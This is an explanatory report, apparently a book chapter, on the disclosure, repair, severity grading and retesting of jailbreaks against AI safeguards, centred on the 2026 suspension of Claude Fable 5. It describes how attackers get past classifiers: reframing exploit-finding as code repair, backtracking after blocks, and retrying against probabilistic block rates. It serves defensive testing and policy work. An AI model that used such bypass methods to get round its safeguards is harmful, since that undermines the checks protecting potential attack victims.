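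| An automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve the safeguards | Still in progress |

Anthropic's account is the only source for the table, and it gives no dates or success rates. But the mixed outcomes make it more credible than a list of five completed repairs would have been.

CyberScoop wrote that the jailbreak behind the restructuring was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its entire architecture instead of trying to patch it. But Anthropic said it restructured because the jailbreak had exposed a whole class of vulnerability. The severity of an attack doesn't determine how much work it takes to fix. The ChatGPT Agent chain could have let a stranger take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed it in a day. A jailbreak that extracts very little could still reveal a design mistake that takes months to correct.

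A developer can train against a single jailbreak that testers report, but an automated system that generates jailbreaks may produce another once that one is blocked. If testers report such a system, the developer would do better to run it against each new version of the safeguard. Anthropic does not say whether the testers gave the company their automated system or only the jailbreaks it produced. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

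### Patching one attack or fixing the class

A patch stops a particular attack, while a class fix removes the condition that made that attack and similar ones possible. Suppose the bookshop's assistant obeys a review that tells it to recommend the reviewer's novel. The shop could block that review's wording, but the next author would write the instruction differently. Or it could have a separate program, with no power to recommend anything, summarise the reviews as a star rating and pass only that to the assistant. The redesign takes more work and loses some useful detail, but it also stops instructions hidden in future reviews.

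Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company trains a classifier on many variations of a reported jailbreak, written by language models. To test the method, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier attack exercise by date, trained the classifier on variations of the earlier half, and measured it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days.

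That is an impressive result for an afternoon's work, and it shows that training on known attacks can protect against some later ones. But the later attacks came from the same exercise, so they probably had much in common with the earlier ones. Anthropic expects some methods to bypass such training entirely and to need a different kind of protection.

CAISI had already found that testing a model only against known attacks can make it look safer than it is. In experiments published in January 2025, it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British testers then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on other tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.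 The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and workplace chat settings.

NIST has since reported on a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack worked against each model. So far, then, developers have patches and partial defences against hijacking but no fix for the whole class of attacks.

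In January 2026, Anthropic explained that its first classifier design had judged inputs and outputs separately, and that some attacks depended on a hidden connection between the two. It replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers, but it used 50% more computing power. Anthropic then added a first check that needs much less computing power. It uses signals from inside the main model and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The combined system adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run the model. In a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless questions, 87% fewer than the original system.

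The results against attackers were also good. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning that no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. All the paper's authors work at Anthropic, so this is again the developer's own test.

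The 2026 system may be the restructuring that the government testers prompted, but this is a guess. The type of weakness fits, and the timing roughly does too. But Anthropic credits only "additional adversarial testing" for the redesign and does not mention the institutes, and the September post had already described a restructuring in the past tense.

### From report to retest

The three accounts agree on most steps of a working procedure, and the developers' response plans supply some of the others. The procedure looks like coordinated disclosure in software, except that the finder stays involved for months.

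1. Channel. The testers have named contacts among the people who build the safeguards and speak to them weekly, or daily when a launch is close. A software finder usually starts with a security team's public address. The direct line saves time because a tester can ask whether a safeguard blocked an attack on purpose or by luck. Outsiders' findings reach OpenAI by less direct routes, which include its bounty programme, its monitoring of social media and the jailbreaks it detects in its own traffic.
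2. Report. Neither government has published one of these reports, so their contents are a matter of inference. OpenAI's staff may have to reproduce the attack and confirm that their systems missed it. For that they would need the exact inputs, the version of the model, a list of the safeguards that were running, the answers that came out and the number of warnings the attack set off. For a universal jailbreak, they would also need to know which requests the tester tried and how many worked. Success rates matter because a model can respond differently to identical inputs. When CAISI repeated five hijacking attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, so an engineer who tries a reported attack once and sees it fail has not disproved the report.
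3. Triage. The developer decides whether the finding is real, whether it matters and who should handle it. Some reports end here. In OpenAI's own biological testing of ChatGPT Agent, 16 of 179 submissions exceeded its risk thresholds, and the company either patched each one or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The GPT-5 card says that OpenAI was acting on "some" of the vulnerabilities FAR.AI had found. Anthropic says its strictest protections do not aim to stop jailbreaks that are not universal, so a narrow jailbreak may be perfectly genuine and still low on the list.
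4. Fix. The developer chooses between a quick repair and a deep one, and sometimes needs both. Anthropic expects to make adjustments to its classifiers within one to ten days in many cases, and allows weeks to months for new defences or changes of architecture. The choice depends on whether the jailbreak is already public, how good and how general its answers are, what the repair would cost and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users.
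5. Retest. The tester tries the original attack on the repaired system, and then tries variations. The developer also keeps the attack for its own use. OpenAI's test set for its monitoring model includes jailbreaks that an earlier version missed, which should reveal whether an old weakness has come back.
6. Next round. The tester looks for whatever the repair has left open or newly exposed. A new model does not necessarily mean a new set of safeguards. OpenAI used the same monitoring models for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT Agent and did not repeat its own measurements of them, so the repairs carried over to the new product and any remaining gaps did too.

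In its May 2025 report, Anthropic expected jailbreaks to keep appearing, with highly effective, publicly known universal ones available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It considered this acceptable because it believed that someone trying to build a weapon would need help over weeks or months, and would have to keep finding new jailbreaks as old ones were fixed. On this view, fixing jailbreaks quickly is part of the safeguard, but the argument depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker needs weeks or months of help. Anthropic admits it is uncertain whether a novice might get a great deal of help in a short time.

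### How the procedure fails

The most likely failure is a patch that stops the reported attack and little else. A retest with the original inputs won't reveal this. Known attacks will succeed less often while new ones work as well as before, as in CAISI's hijacking experiment. Testers can check for this by leaving some variations of the attack out of the report and trying them only after the repair. If those still work, the patch blocks only a few examples. Testers would then have to share the withheld variations soon afterwards so the developer can fix the weakness.

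A report can also go to the wrong team. None of the public accounts describes such a case, but the ChatGPT Agent chain shows how it could happen. If CAISI had sent only the two software flaws to OpenAI's security engineers, the engineers could reasonably have dismissed them as harmless, as CAISI itself nearly did. If it had sent only the hijack to a team that trains classifiers, that team might have trained the classifier to catch the planted text and left both software flaws for another hijack to exploit. Classifier training also would not have fixed the gap in OpenAI's biological safeguards that let content pass without triggering moderation.

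In these cases the team that received the report could do its job well and see its own metrics improve while the attack still worked on the whole product. Only a test of the complete product would reveal the mistake. This may be part of why OpenAI found the institute's end-to-end tests "especially beneficial". OpenAI's protocol for ChatGPT Agent also sends every vulnerability to one rapid remediation team, which assesses it and is responsible for fixing it. That reduces the risk of misrouting, though the team still has to recognise which specialists it needs.

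Some repairs block too many harmless requests. After Anthropic trained its classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, it blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in one difficult biology set, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought more training examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this. Government testers are unlikely to notice the problem because they spend their time trying to get harmful answers. Researchers and students notice it when the system refuses ordinary work, and enough complaints could push a developer to loosen a repair the testers had approved.

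A repair may also reach one product but not another, because the same model can serve a chat application, a programming interface and an agent, each with its own settings. Anthropic says it tests whether its safeguards perform consistently across them. A tester who retests only the product where the weakness first appeared would not learn whether the repair works in the others.

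## Judging how serious a weakness is: the Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about how serious one bypass of Claude Fable 5 was, and the government's decision kept the model off the market for nearly three weeks. Researchers at Amazon found the bypass, and the government acted on a report of it without an agreed way to measure how serious the problem was.

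### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday, 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving trusted partners a powerful model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept its customers from using the same capabilities.

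In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. It also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The bookshop assistant that must never give away an ending could have a similar margin if it refused to discuss the last third of any novel. A customer who gets it to describe chapter 22 of 30 has got past a safeguard but still doesn't know the ending. Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about whether Amazon's researchers had got beyond the safety margin.

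Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute and several private organisations had already helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reports from the model's own documentation that the British institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak worked only for a limited range of requests.

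Amazon's finding reached the government when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The administration then contacted Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Three days after the suspension, it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first told Anthropic, according to a separate Fortune article (2026). Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had good contacts at the company and little obvious reason to want the product withdrawn. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that the company does not share details of such discussions.

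| Date (2026) | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 0 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | 3 | The government, by now aware of Amazon's report, issues an export-control directive, and Anthropic switches off both models for all users |
| 13 June | 4 | A Trump adviser gives the administration's account on X |
| 26 June | 17 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations; Fable 5 stays off |
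| 30 June | 21 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | 22 | Fable 5 returns with an additional classifier |

The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. CNAS says this was the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

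The order also covered Mythos 5, although its users could reach the underlying skills without getting past Fable 5's safeguards. A directive aimed only at the bypass would not have needed to include Mythos 5. The government then allowed Mythos 5 back first, for a limited group. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that the negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

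### Whether Anthropic refused a fix

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's version the day after the directive. He wrote that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. His account appears in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

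Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 such a threat. But an administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model.

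These accounts overlap more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Nobody disputes that Anthropic left Fable 5 running until the directive arrived, at 5.21 p.m. by Anthropic's record. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The model stayed up for a few hours after the directive arrived. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that queried it every minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9.59 p.m.

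So Anthropic very probably did decline to withdraw the model voluntarily. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* also describes it that way. It is less clear that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass. The company had said in 2025 that adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, and the classifier that satisfied the government arrived 18 days after the directive. Nobody could have trained and checked one in 90 minutes. If the demand was to fix the bypass that afternoon or withdraw the model, Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it, and the same phone call could be described as Anthropic refusing to fix the bypass or never getting the chance.

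Neither side has published the letter, a record of the calls or the date Anthropic first heard of the bypass. That date matters most for comparing this case with software disclosure. Under the usual software rules, Amazon would have written to Anthropic first. At most three days passed between the public release and the directive, less than the seven days Project Zero allows for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

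### What evidence Anthropic saw

Anthropic said on 12 June that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of one possible narrow jailbreak. But in the same statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. It did not say who supplied the report. Anthropic later gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist who runs Luta Security.

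By that evening, Anthropic could examine the technical finding but not the government's reasons for treating it as a threat to national security. A developer can test whether a bypass works, but it can't respond to concerns about a risk that nobody has described. Officials may have held information they did not want to share.

One such piece of information may have concerned China. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor did not name its sources, and it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion or how officials had arrived at it. The suspicion would explain much of the hurry if it was right, but outsiders cannot give it much weight without the evidence.

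Sources also disagree about how many findings the government received. The Decoder reports that Amazon and five other companies raised concerns, and CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Its 30 June account covers only Amazon's report, so if the other companies sent technical findings, nobody has published an assessment of them.

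### How much the bypass unlocked

Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but helped when the researchers asked it to repair the code. According to Moussouris's published criticism, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then did several steps by hand to turn the model's repairs into scripts that test those repairs.

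Anthropic's descriptions became slightly less reassuring over time. On 12 June it described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it said that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same output that Moussouris described as a test script, because one way to check a security fix is to try the attack it should stop. An official can therefore see the start of an attack tool in code that a defender considers a routine test.

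To measure what the bypass added, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no skills unique to Mythos 5 and had reached only into the safety margin.

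This test is the strongest published evidence on how serious the bypass was, and it shows that an attacker gained nothing from the particular answers in the report. But Anthropic, the model's developer, ran the test itself and did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or how much help each model received. These details matter because researchers who already know where a flaw is can easily make a weaker model look as capable as a stronger one.

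A larger gap in the evidence is that Amazon tested the bypass on known and planted flaws, which other models can be expected to find. The advantage of Mythos 5 is that it finds flaws other models miss, and the bypass could still have given access to that ability on harder code. To find out, a tester would need to try the bypass on code with flaws that no weaker model can find and compare the answers with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it has not described a test of this sort.

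Moussouris argued that the model was working as intended when the bypass occurred. People who defend software need a model to fix the flaws in a file, explain the repair and write tests that confirm it. In her view, the requests succeeded because they were defensive, and a developer cannot remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Willison agreed, and worried that officials without technical training might end up banning any model that helps people secure their own software. Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report, but she said the company was not paying her.

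Later events partly support her. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks other phrasings. The company admits that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users complained within days that the model had become worse at ordinary work.

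Her argument also has a weakness, because readers can learn from a repair where the flaw was and what was wrong. Anthropic itself says that people can sometimes build an attack from a public report or a security patch, and gives this as its reason for blocking the automatic writing of exploits. Its published list of uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block includes exploit development, in the high-risk category. The one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report therefore fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". The classifiers seem to have missed something they were meant to stop, even if the result was harmless because Haiku 4.5 could have written it.

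CAISI has tested the safeguards, but only Anthropic, the developer, appears to have published an account of its view. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments that same month, so its silence does not suggest disagreement. Even if Anthropic has reported the view accurately, it applies to the safeguards as a whole, which could be very strong and still have a serious hole.

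Private testers have also found the safeguards strong. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within the scope of its tests. It estimated that finding one, if one exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four models it tested, $58 was enough. These results are about broad jailbreaks and Amazon found a narrow one, so they are not evidence of how serious Amazon's finding was.

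### Scales for grading a jailbreak

Software engineers would have started such an argument with a score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Graders choose from fixed options that describe how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or a victim's cooperation, and how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. A published formula turns those choices into a base score, and 9 or above counts as critical. Graders publish their choices with the score, so anyone who disagrees can point to the option they would change.

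CVSS works badly for jailbreaks because it measures damage to the system that has the flaw. Amazon's bypass did not expose anyone's data on Anthropic's servers or disable the service, so it would probably score close to zero. CAISI's attack chain against ChatGPT Agent would score high, because the product's own users would have suffered the damage. When someone jailbreaks a model to get help with a cyber-attack, the damage falls on people who may never have used the model. The amount of damage depends on what the model's answer lets the attacker do that they could not do before.

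On 30 June, Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed four criteria for grading jailbreaks on that basis. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique.

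In July, Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders add up scores on the four criteria, but a capability gain of zero ends the grading at CJS-0, whatever the other three scores are. Otherwise, graders may raise the level but not lower it, for example because one answer revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, because no quick repair exists, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another open weakness.

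The draft's main example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have received a serious grade. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Under CVSS, Log4Shell itself scored the maximum of 10 in 2021 and still does, because the base score describes the flaw and doesn't change as attackers' other options improve.

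CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for a single prompt, many prompts in one field, or many fields. Depth is whether it holds for one exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and whether people could get it without the jailbreak. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. Depth has no direct equivalent in the other proposals, and it matters more as models do longer tasks. A jailbreak that produces one good answer before the classifier blocks it is much less useful to an attacker than one that keeps working through a day of agent work.

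The newest scale is the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the Frontier Model Forum released as version 1.0 in the autumn. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its aim as a common method for measuring attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "a rough analog" to CVSS and notes that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

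| Scale | What graders rate | How they reach a result | Effect if ordinary tools already give the same help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Ease of attack; damage to the system with the flaw | A formula gives 0 to 10 | None on the base score |
| CJS (draft) | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | They add the scores to get one of five levels, which they may raise | CJS-0 |
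| Frontier Model Forum (version 1.0) | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery, each from 0 to 3 | They add a severity part and a likelihood part; capability gain limits the total both ways | A zero for capability gain, which leaves the jailbreak to ordinary company policy |
| CNAS | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | They use judgement, with no formula | A low rating on one axis of four |

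Some graders leave the attacker's gain out entirely. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the scoring system of a bounty programme for AI flaws that Mozilla started. Its score is

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which the tactic transfers, and F the average quality of the answers. In the programme's own example, a tactic that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95. The formula is easy to check and suits a programme that has to pay finders consistently. But a tactic that extracts facts from a school chemistry book could score as high as one that extracts a weapon design.

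### Scoring the Amazon report

If weaker models provide the same help without any bypass, as Anthropic says, the capability gain is zero and the report is CJS-0 on its scale, regardless of the other three criteria. If the technique had instead unlocked skills that only Mythos 5 has, the capability gain could be as high as 4 and the other criteria would count.

| Axis | If weaker models give the same help | If the bypass reaches skills unique to Mythos 5 |
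|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | 0, so the grade is CJS-0 | Up to 4 |
| CJS: breadth | Not counted | Above 0, since the technique worked on more than one flaw |
| CJS: ease of weaponization | Not counted | Middling: a simple request, then several steps by hand |
| CJS: discoverability | Not counted | Anything from 0 to the maximum |
| CNAS: universality | Several requests in one field | The same |
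| CNAS: depth | Probably short exchanges, with people doing the later steps | Unknown, because nobody has described a longer test |
| CNAS: unlocks | Low | High |
| CNAS: diffusion | High within days | High within days |

The scores for breadth, ease and universality are estimates from the public descriptions, and another grader could reasonably change them. Only capability gain can move the CJS grade between "informational" and a level that might justify urgent action. Anthropic and the government disagreed about capability gain, and the published evidence settles that question for the easy flaws in Amazon's report but not for harder ones. A grader with only that evidence would have to assign CJS-0 and note that the grade covers only the answers shown.

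CNAS's axes give a less clear answer. By Anthropic's account, the bypass is narrow and unlocks little, but almost anybody could reproduce it, because the press printed the wording within days of the suspension. CNAS does not say how officials should weigh high diffusion against low unlocks. Wide access to something harmless is presumably harmless, which is the reasoning behind the automatic zero in the CJS draft. An official worried about China might instead treat wide access as a reason to act first and test later.

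The discoverability score in the CJS draft is ambiguous. A technique that is "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets the maximum, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get 0. On 11 June, Amazon's bypass arguably fit both descriptions. The suspension then raised the score by making the technique widely known. An instruction to score whichever reading is worse would remove the ambiguity.

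A moving baseline is a sound way to measure risk, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from the jailbreak. But if poorly protected models count as tools the attacker already has, a jailbreak of a well-protected model becomes less serious each time a competitor releases an almost equally capable model with weak safeguards. Tom's Hardware gives models with fewer safeguards as one example of the alternatives considered in the Forum's approach. FAR.AI's finding that $24 was enough to break Grok 4.5 for cyber-attacks suggests how far a single careless developer could lower the severity grades of jailbreaks in everyone's models. The lower grades would be accurate, but they would give other developers less reason to repair their own models.

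### Who should do the grading

Developers usually grade the jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers often use unpublished rubrics, and that a flaw in one company's top category might barely interest another. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside attack, so they have a reason to give jailbreaks low grades. Gleave says that, in his own testing, companies listen to findings but dispute how serious they are. He and Barton-Cooper support the CJS scale, and want an independent expert to hear appeals and companies to publish how often they overrule the expert.

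The CJS draft also has a conflict of interest, because Anthropic led the work on the scale, which grades Anthropic's own recent incident at the lowest level. This does not make the scale wrong, and Amazon's presence among the partners gives some protection. But the grade depends so heavily on one criterion that it matters a great deal who measures that criterion.

CNAS wants the government to build a standing process for judging how serious a jailbreak is, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials would take in new jailbreak reports, reproduce the attack and its variations, try it on models across the industry, rate the risk, share the result within the government and authorise publication in a way that limits the danger. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Depending on the rating, officials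 could ask for a patch or a broader correction, restrict access to users with a verified identity, or in the worst cases cut off public access. They could also help likely targets strengthen their own systems, which would also protect them against attackers using other models.

The most useful step after the Amazon report would have been to try the attack on other companies' models. Anthropic had to do this itself, and it made at least a preliminary comparison with GPT-5.5 on the day of the directive. CAISI has tested dozens of models and could probably have run the same comparison, with harder code added, in a day or two. The controls might still have followed, but the two sides would have had a measurement to argue about.

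The proposal has drawbacks. The NSA is one of the agencies that might prefer to leave a weakness unfixed and use it, since it attacks foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. Giving the same two bodies the power to authorise publication would also let the government keep a finding secret for its own reasons, and CNAS does not propose a deadline that would limit this.

The vulnerability clearinghouse that Anthropic has promised to join may already provide part of the machinery. Section 2(d) of President Trump's executive order of 2 June, ten days before the directive, set it up as an interagency body. Anthropic worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies while they developed the approach behind the order. The clearinghouse would be a natural place to send the flaws that a model like Mythos 5 finds in other people's code,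 but it is less clear that it could handle a flaw in the model's own safeguards, which CVSS hardly measures. None of the participants has described sending Amazon's report through it, and the report went by telephone from a chief executive to a cabinet secretary.

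## Checking that the fix holds

The extra classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. A software patch is expected to stop an attack completely. After Linux corrected the Dirty Pipe flaw, the method Kellermann reported no longer worked on any patched machine, however often an attacker tried it. A safeguard fix usually makes an attack less likely to succeed but not impossible, so a tester has to measure how much the fix lowers the success rate.

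### Why a fix only changes the odds

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same hijacking attack in CAISI's repeated tests could fail on one try and succeed on another. A classifier adds a different kind of uncertainty. It scores each exchange, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. Retraining the classifier changes the scores of many inputs at once, including some that nobody has tested.

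Training the main model has side effects too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, responded safely to 94.3% of OpenAI's severe biology prompts without its monitors, slightly less than the 95.8% for GPT-5.5. Sol also wrongly refused far fewer harmless biology prompts, and handled 98.9% of them correctly, up from 91.7%.

If a safeguard blocks a share *b* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries *n* times has a 1 − *b*ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once. At a 99% block rate and 100 tries, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

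| Block rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Each extra nine in a safeguard's reliability makes the attacker do about ten times as much work, so an improvement from 99% to 99.9% matters as much as one from 90% to 99%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and a 99% block rate can describe two different situations. Every wording of the attack might succeed 1% of the time, so the attacker needs about 100 tries for each answer. Or one wording in 100 might always work while the rest never do, so the attacker only has to find it once and can then ask as many questions as he likes. Testers can distinguish the two by repeating the wordings that succeed.

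Getting past a safeguard also doesn't guarantee useful help. Anthropic says that in the small share of cases where the new Fable 5 classifier doesn't block Amazon's technique, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

### Reading a clean test

Testers often report that an attack failed every time they tried it. If its true success rate were 1%, they would still see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. By a shortcut called the rule of three, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, after *n* failures and no successes. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tries without a success.

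Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports many more attempts. By 5 June, a public bounty contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. A private contest on Fable 5 itself had received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. By the rule of three, the success rate per attempt was below about 0.003% for universal jailbreaks in the public contest and below 0.15% for any jailbreak in the private one.

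Those limits apply to the attempts these participants made. Anthropic estimates that the public contest took about 1,000 hours of effort, which works out at 36 seconds an attempt, so most were probably quick tries. It also cautions that participants could not automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, and that the public contest used Claude Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical safeguards. The limits may not hold against a skilled team that learns from each failure, such as the British institute's.

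### How flags and bans change the sum

The table assumes that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose instead that the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts. At a 99% block rate, one account gives the attacker about a 10% chance of success, and he needs ten accounts to get back to 63%. The block rate is the same, but the attacker now needs a new account, and perhaps a new identity check, for every ten tries.

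A developer can also make later attempts harder. OpenAI says it may move a suspicious account to a more restrictive blocking configuration before it considers a ban. If each try starts with a 1% chance of success and ten blocked attempts cut that to 0.1%, an attacker who makes 100 tries in total has a 17% chance of getting through at least once.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with real numbers, because its thresholds vary between products and change over time. Government testers can get closer, since their accounts stay open while they search. If they report how many flags they triggered while finding a successful attack, the developer can work out how many ordinary accounts would have been closed during the same search.

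Bans have less effect when many people share one account. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models sends all its customers' requests through its own account. OpenAI lets the business attach an identifier for each end user so that enforcement can target the person responsible, but this works only if the business does it.

### What a retest has to include

It makes sense to start by repeating the reported attack, using the arithmetic above to choose the number of attempts. To claim a success rate below 1%, a developer needs roughly 300 failed attempts, which an automated script can collect quickly for short questions. If each attempt takes hours, 300 runs use a lot of computing time, so testers may have to make a looser claim and say so.

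Variants of the attack matter more, as CAISI's experiment with new hijacking attacks showed. The results from Anthropic's outside testers also depended on which attacks they used. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single questions. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, had found an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and spent five days adapting it to the launch version. The adapted attack got a model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, so Anthropic's improvements had made the attack harder but had not stopped it.

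Long agentic tasks need their own test because a jailbreak that usually works on single questions can still fail over many steps. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyber-attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so the effort rises steeply for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each one. If a jailbreak has a 90% chance of working at each of 50 steps, its chance of getting through all of them in one run is about 0.5%. At 99% a step, the chance is about 60%.

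That changes if the attacker can go back one step after a block and try again. The jailbreak that works 90% of the time then needs only about 56 tries to finish the 50 steps. Testers should do the same wherever a real attacker could. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could go back, and allowed it up to 400 turns to make a model complete short cyber tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic believes the 5% reflects simple tasks that also have defensive uses, though it is still trying to reduce the figure.

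How much useful work a model does before safeguards flag it is as important as the share of runs they flag. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but the flag came after 27 turns on average.

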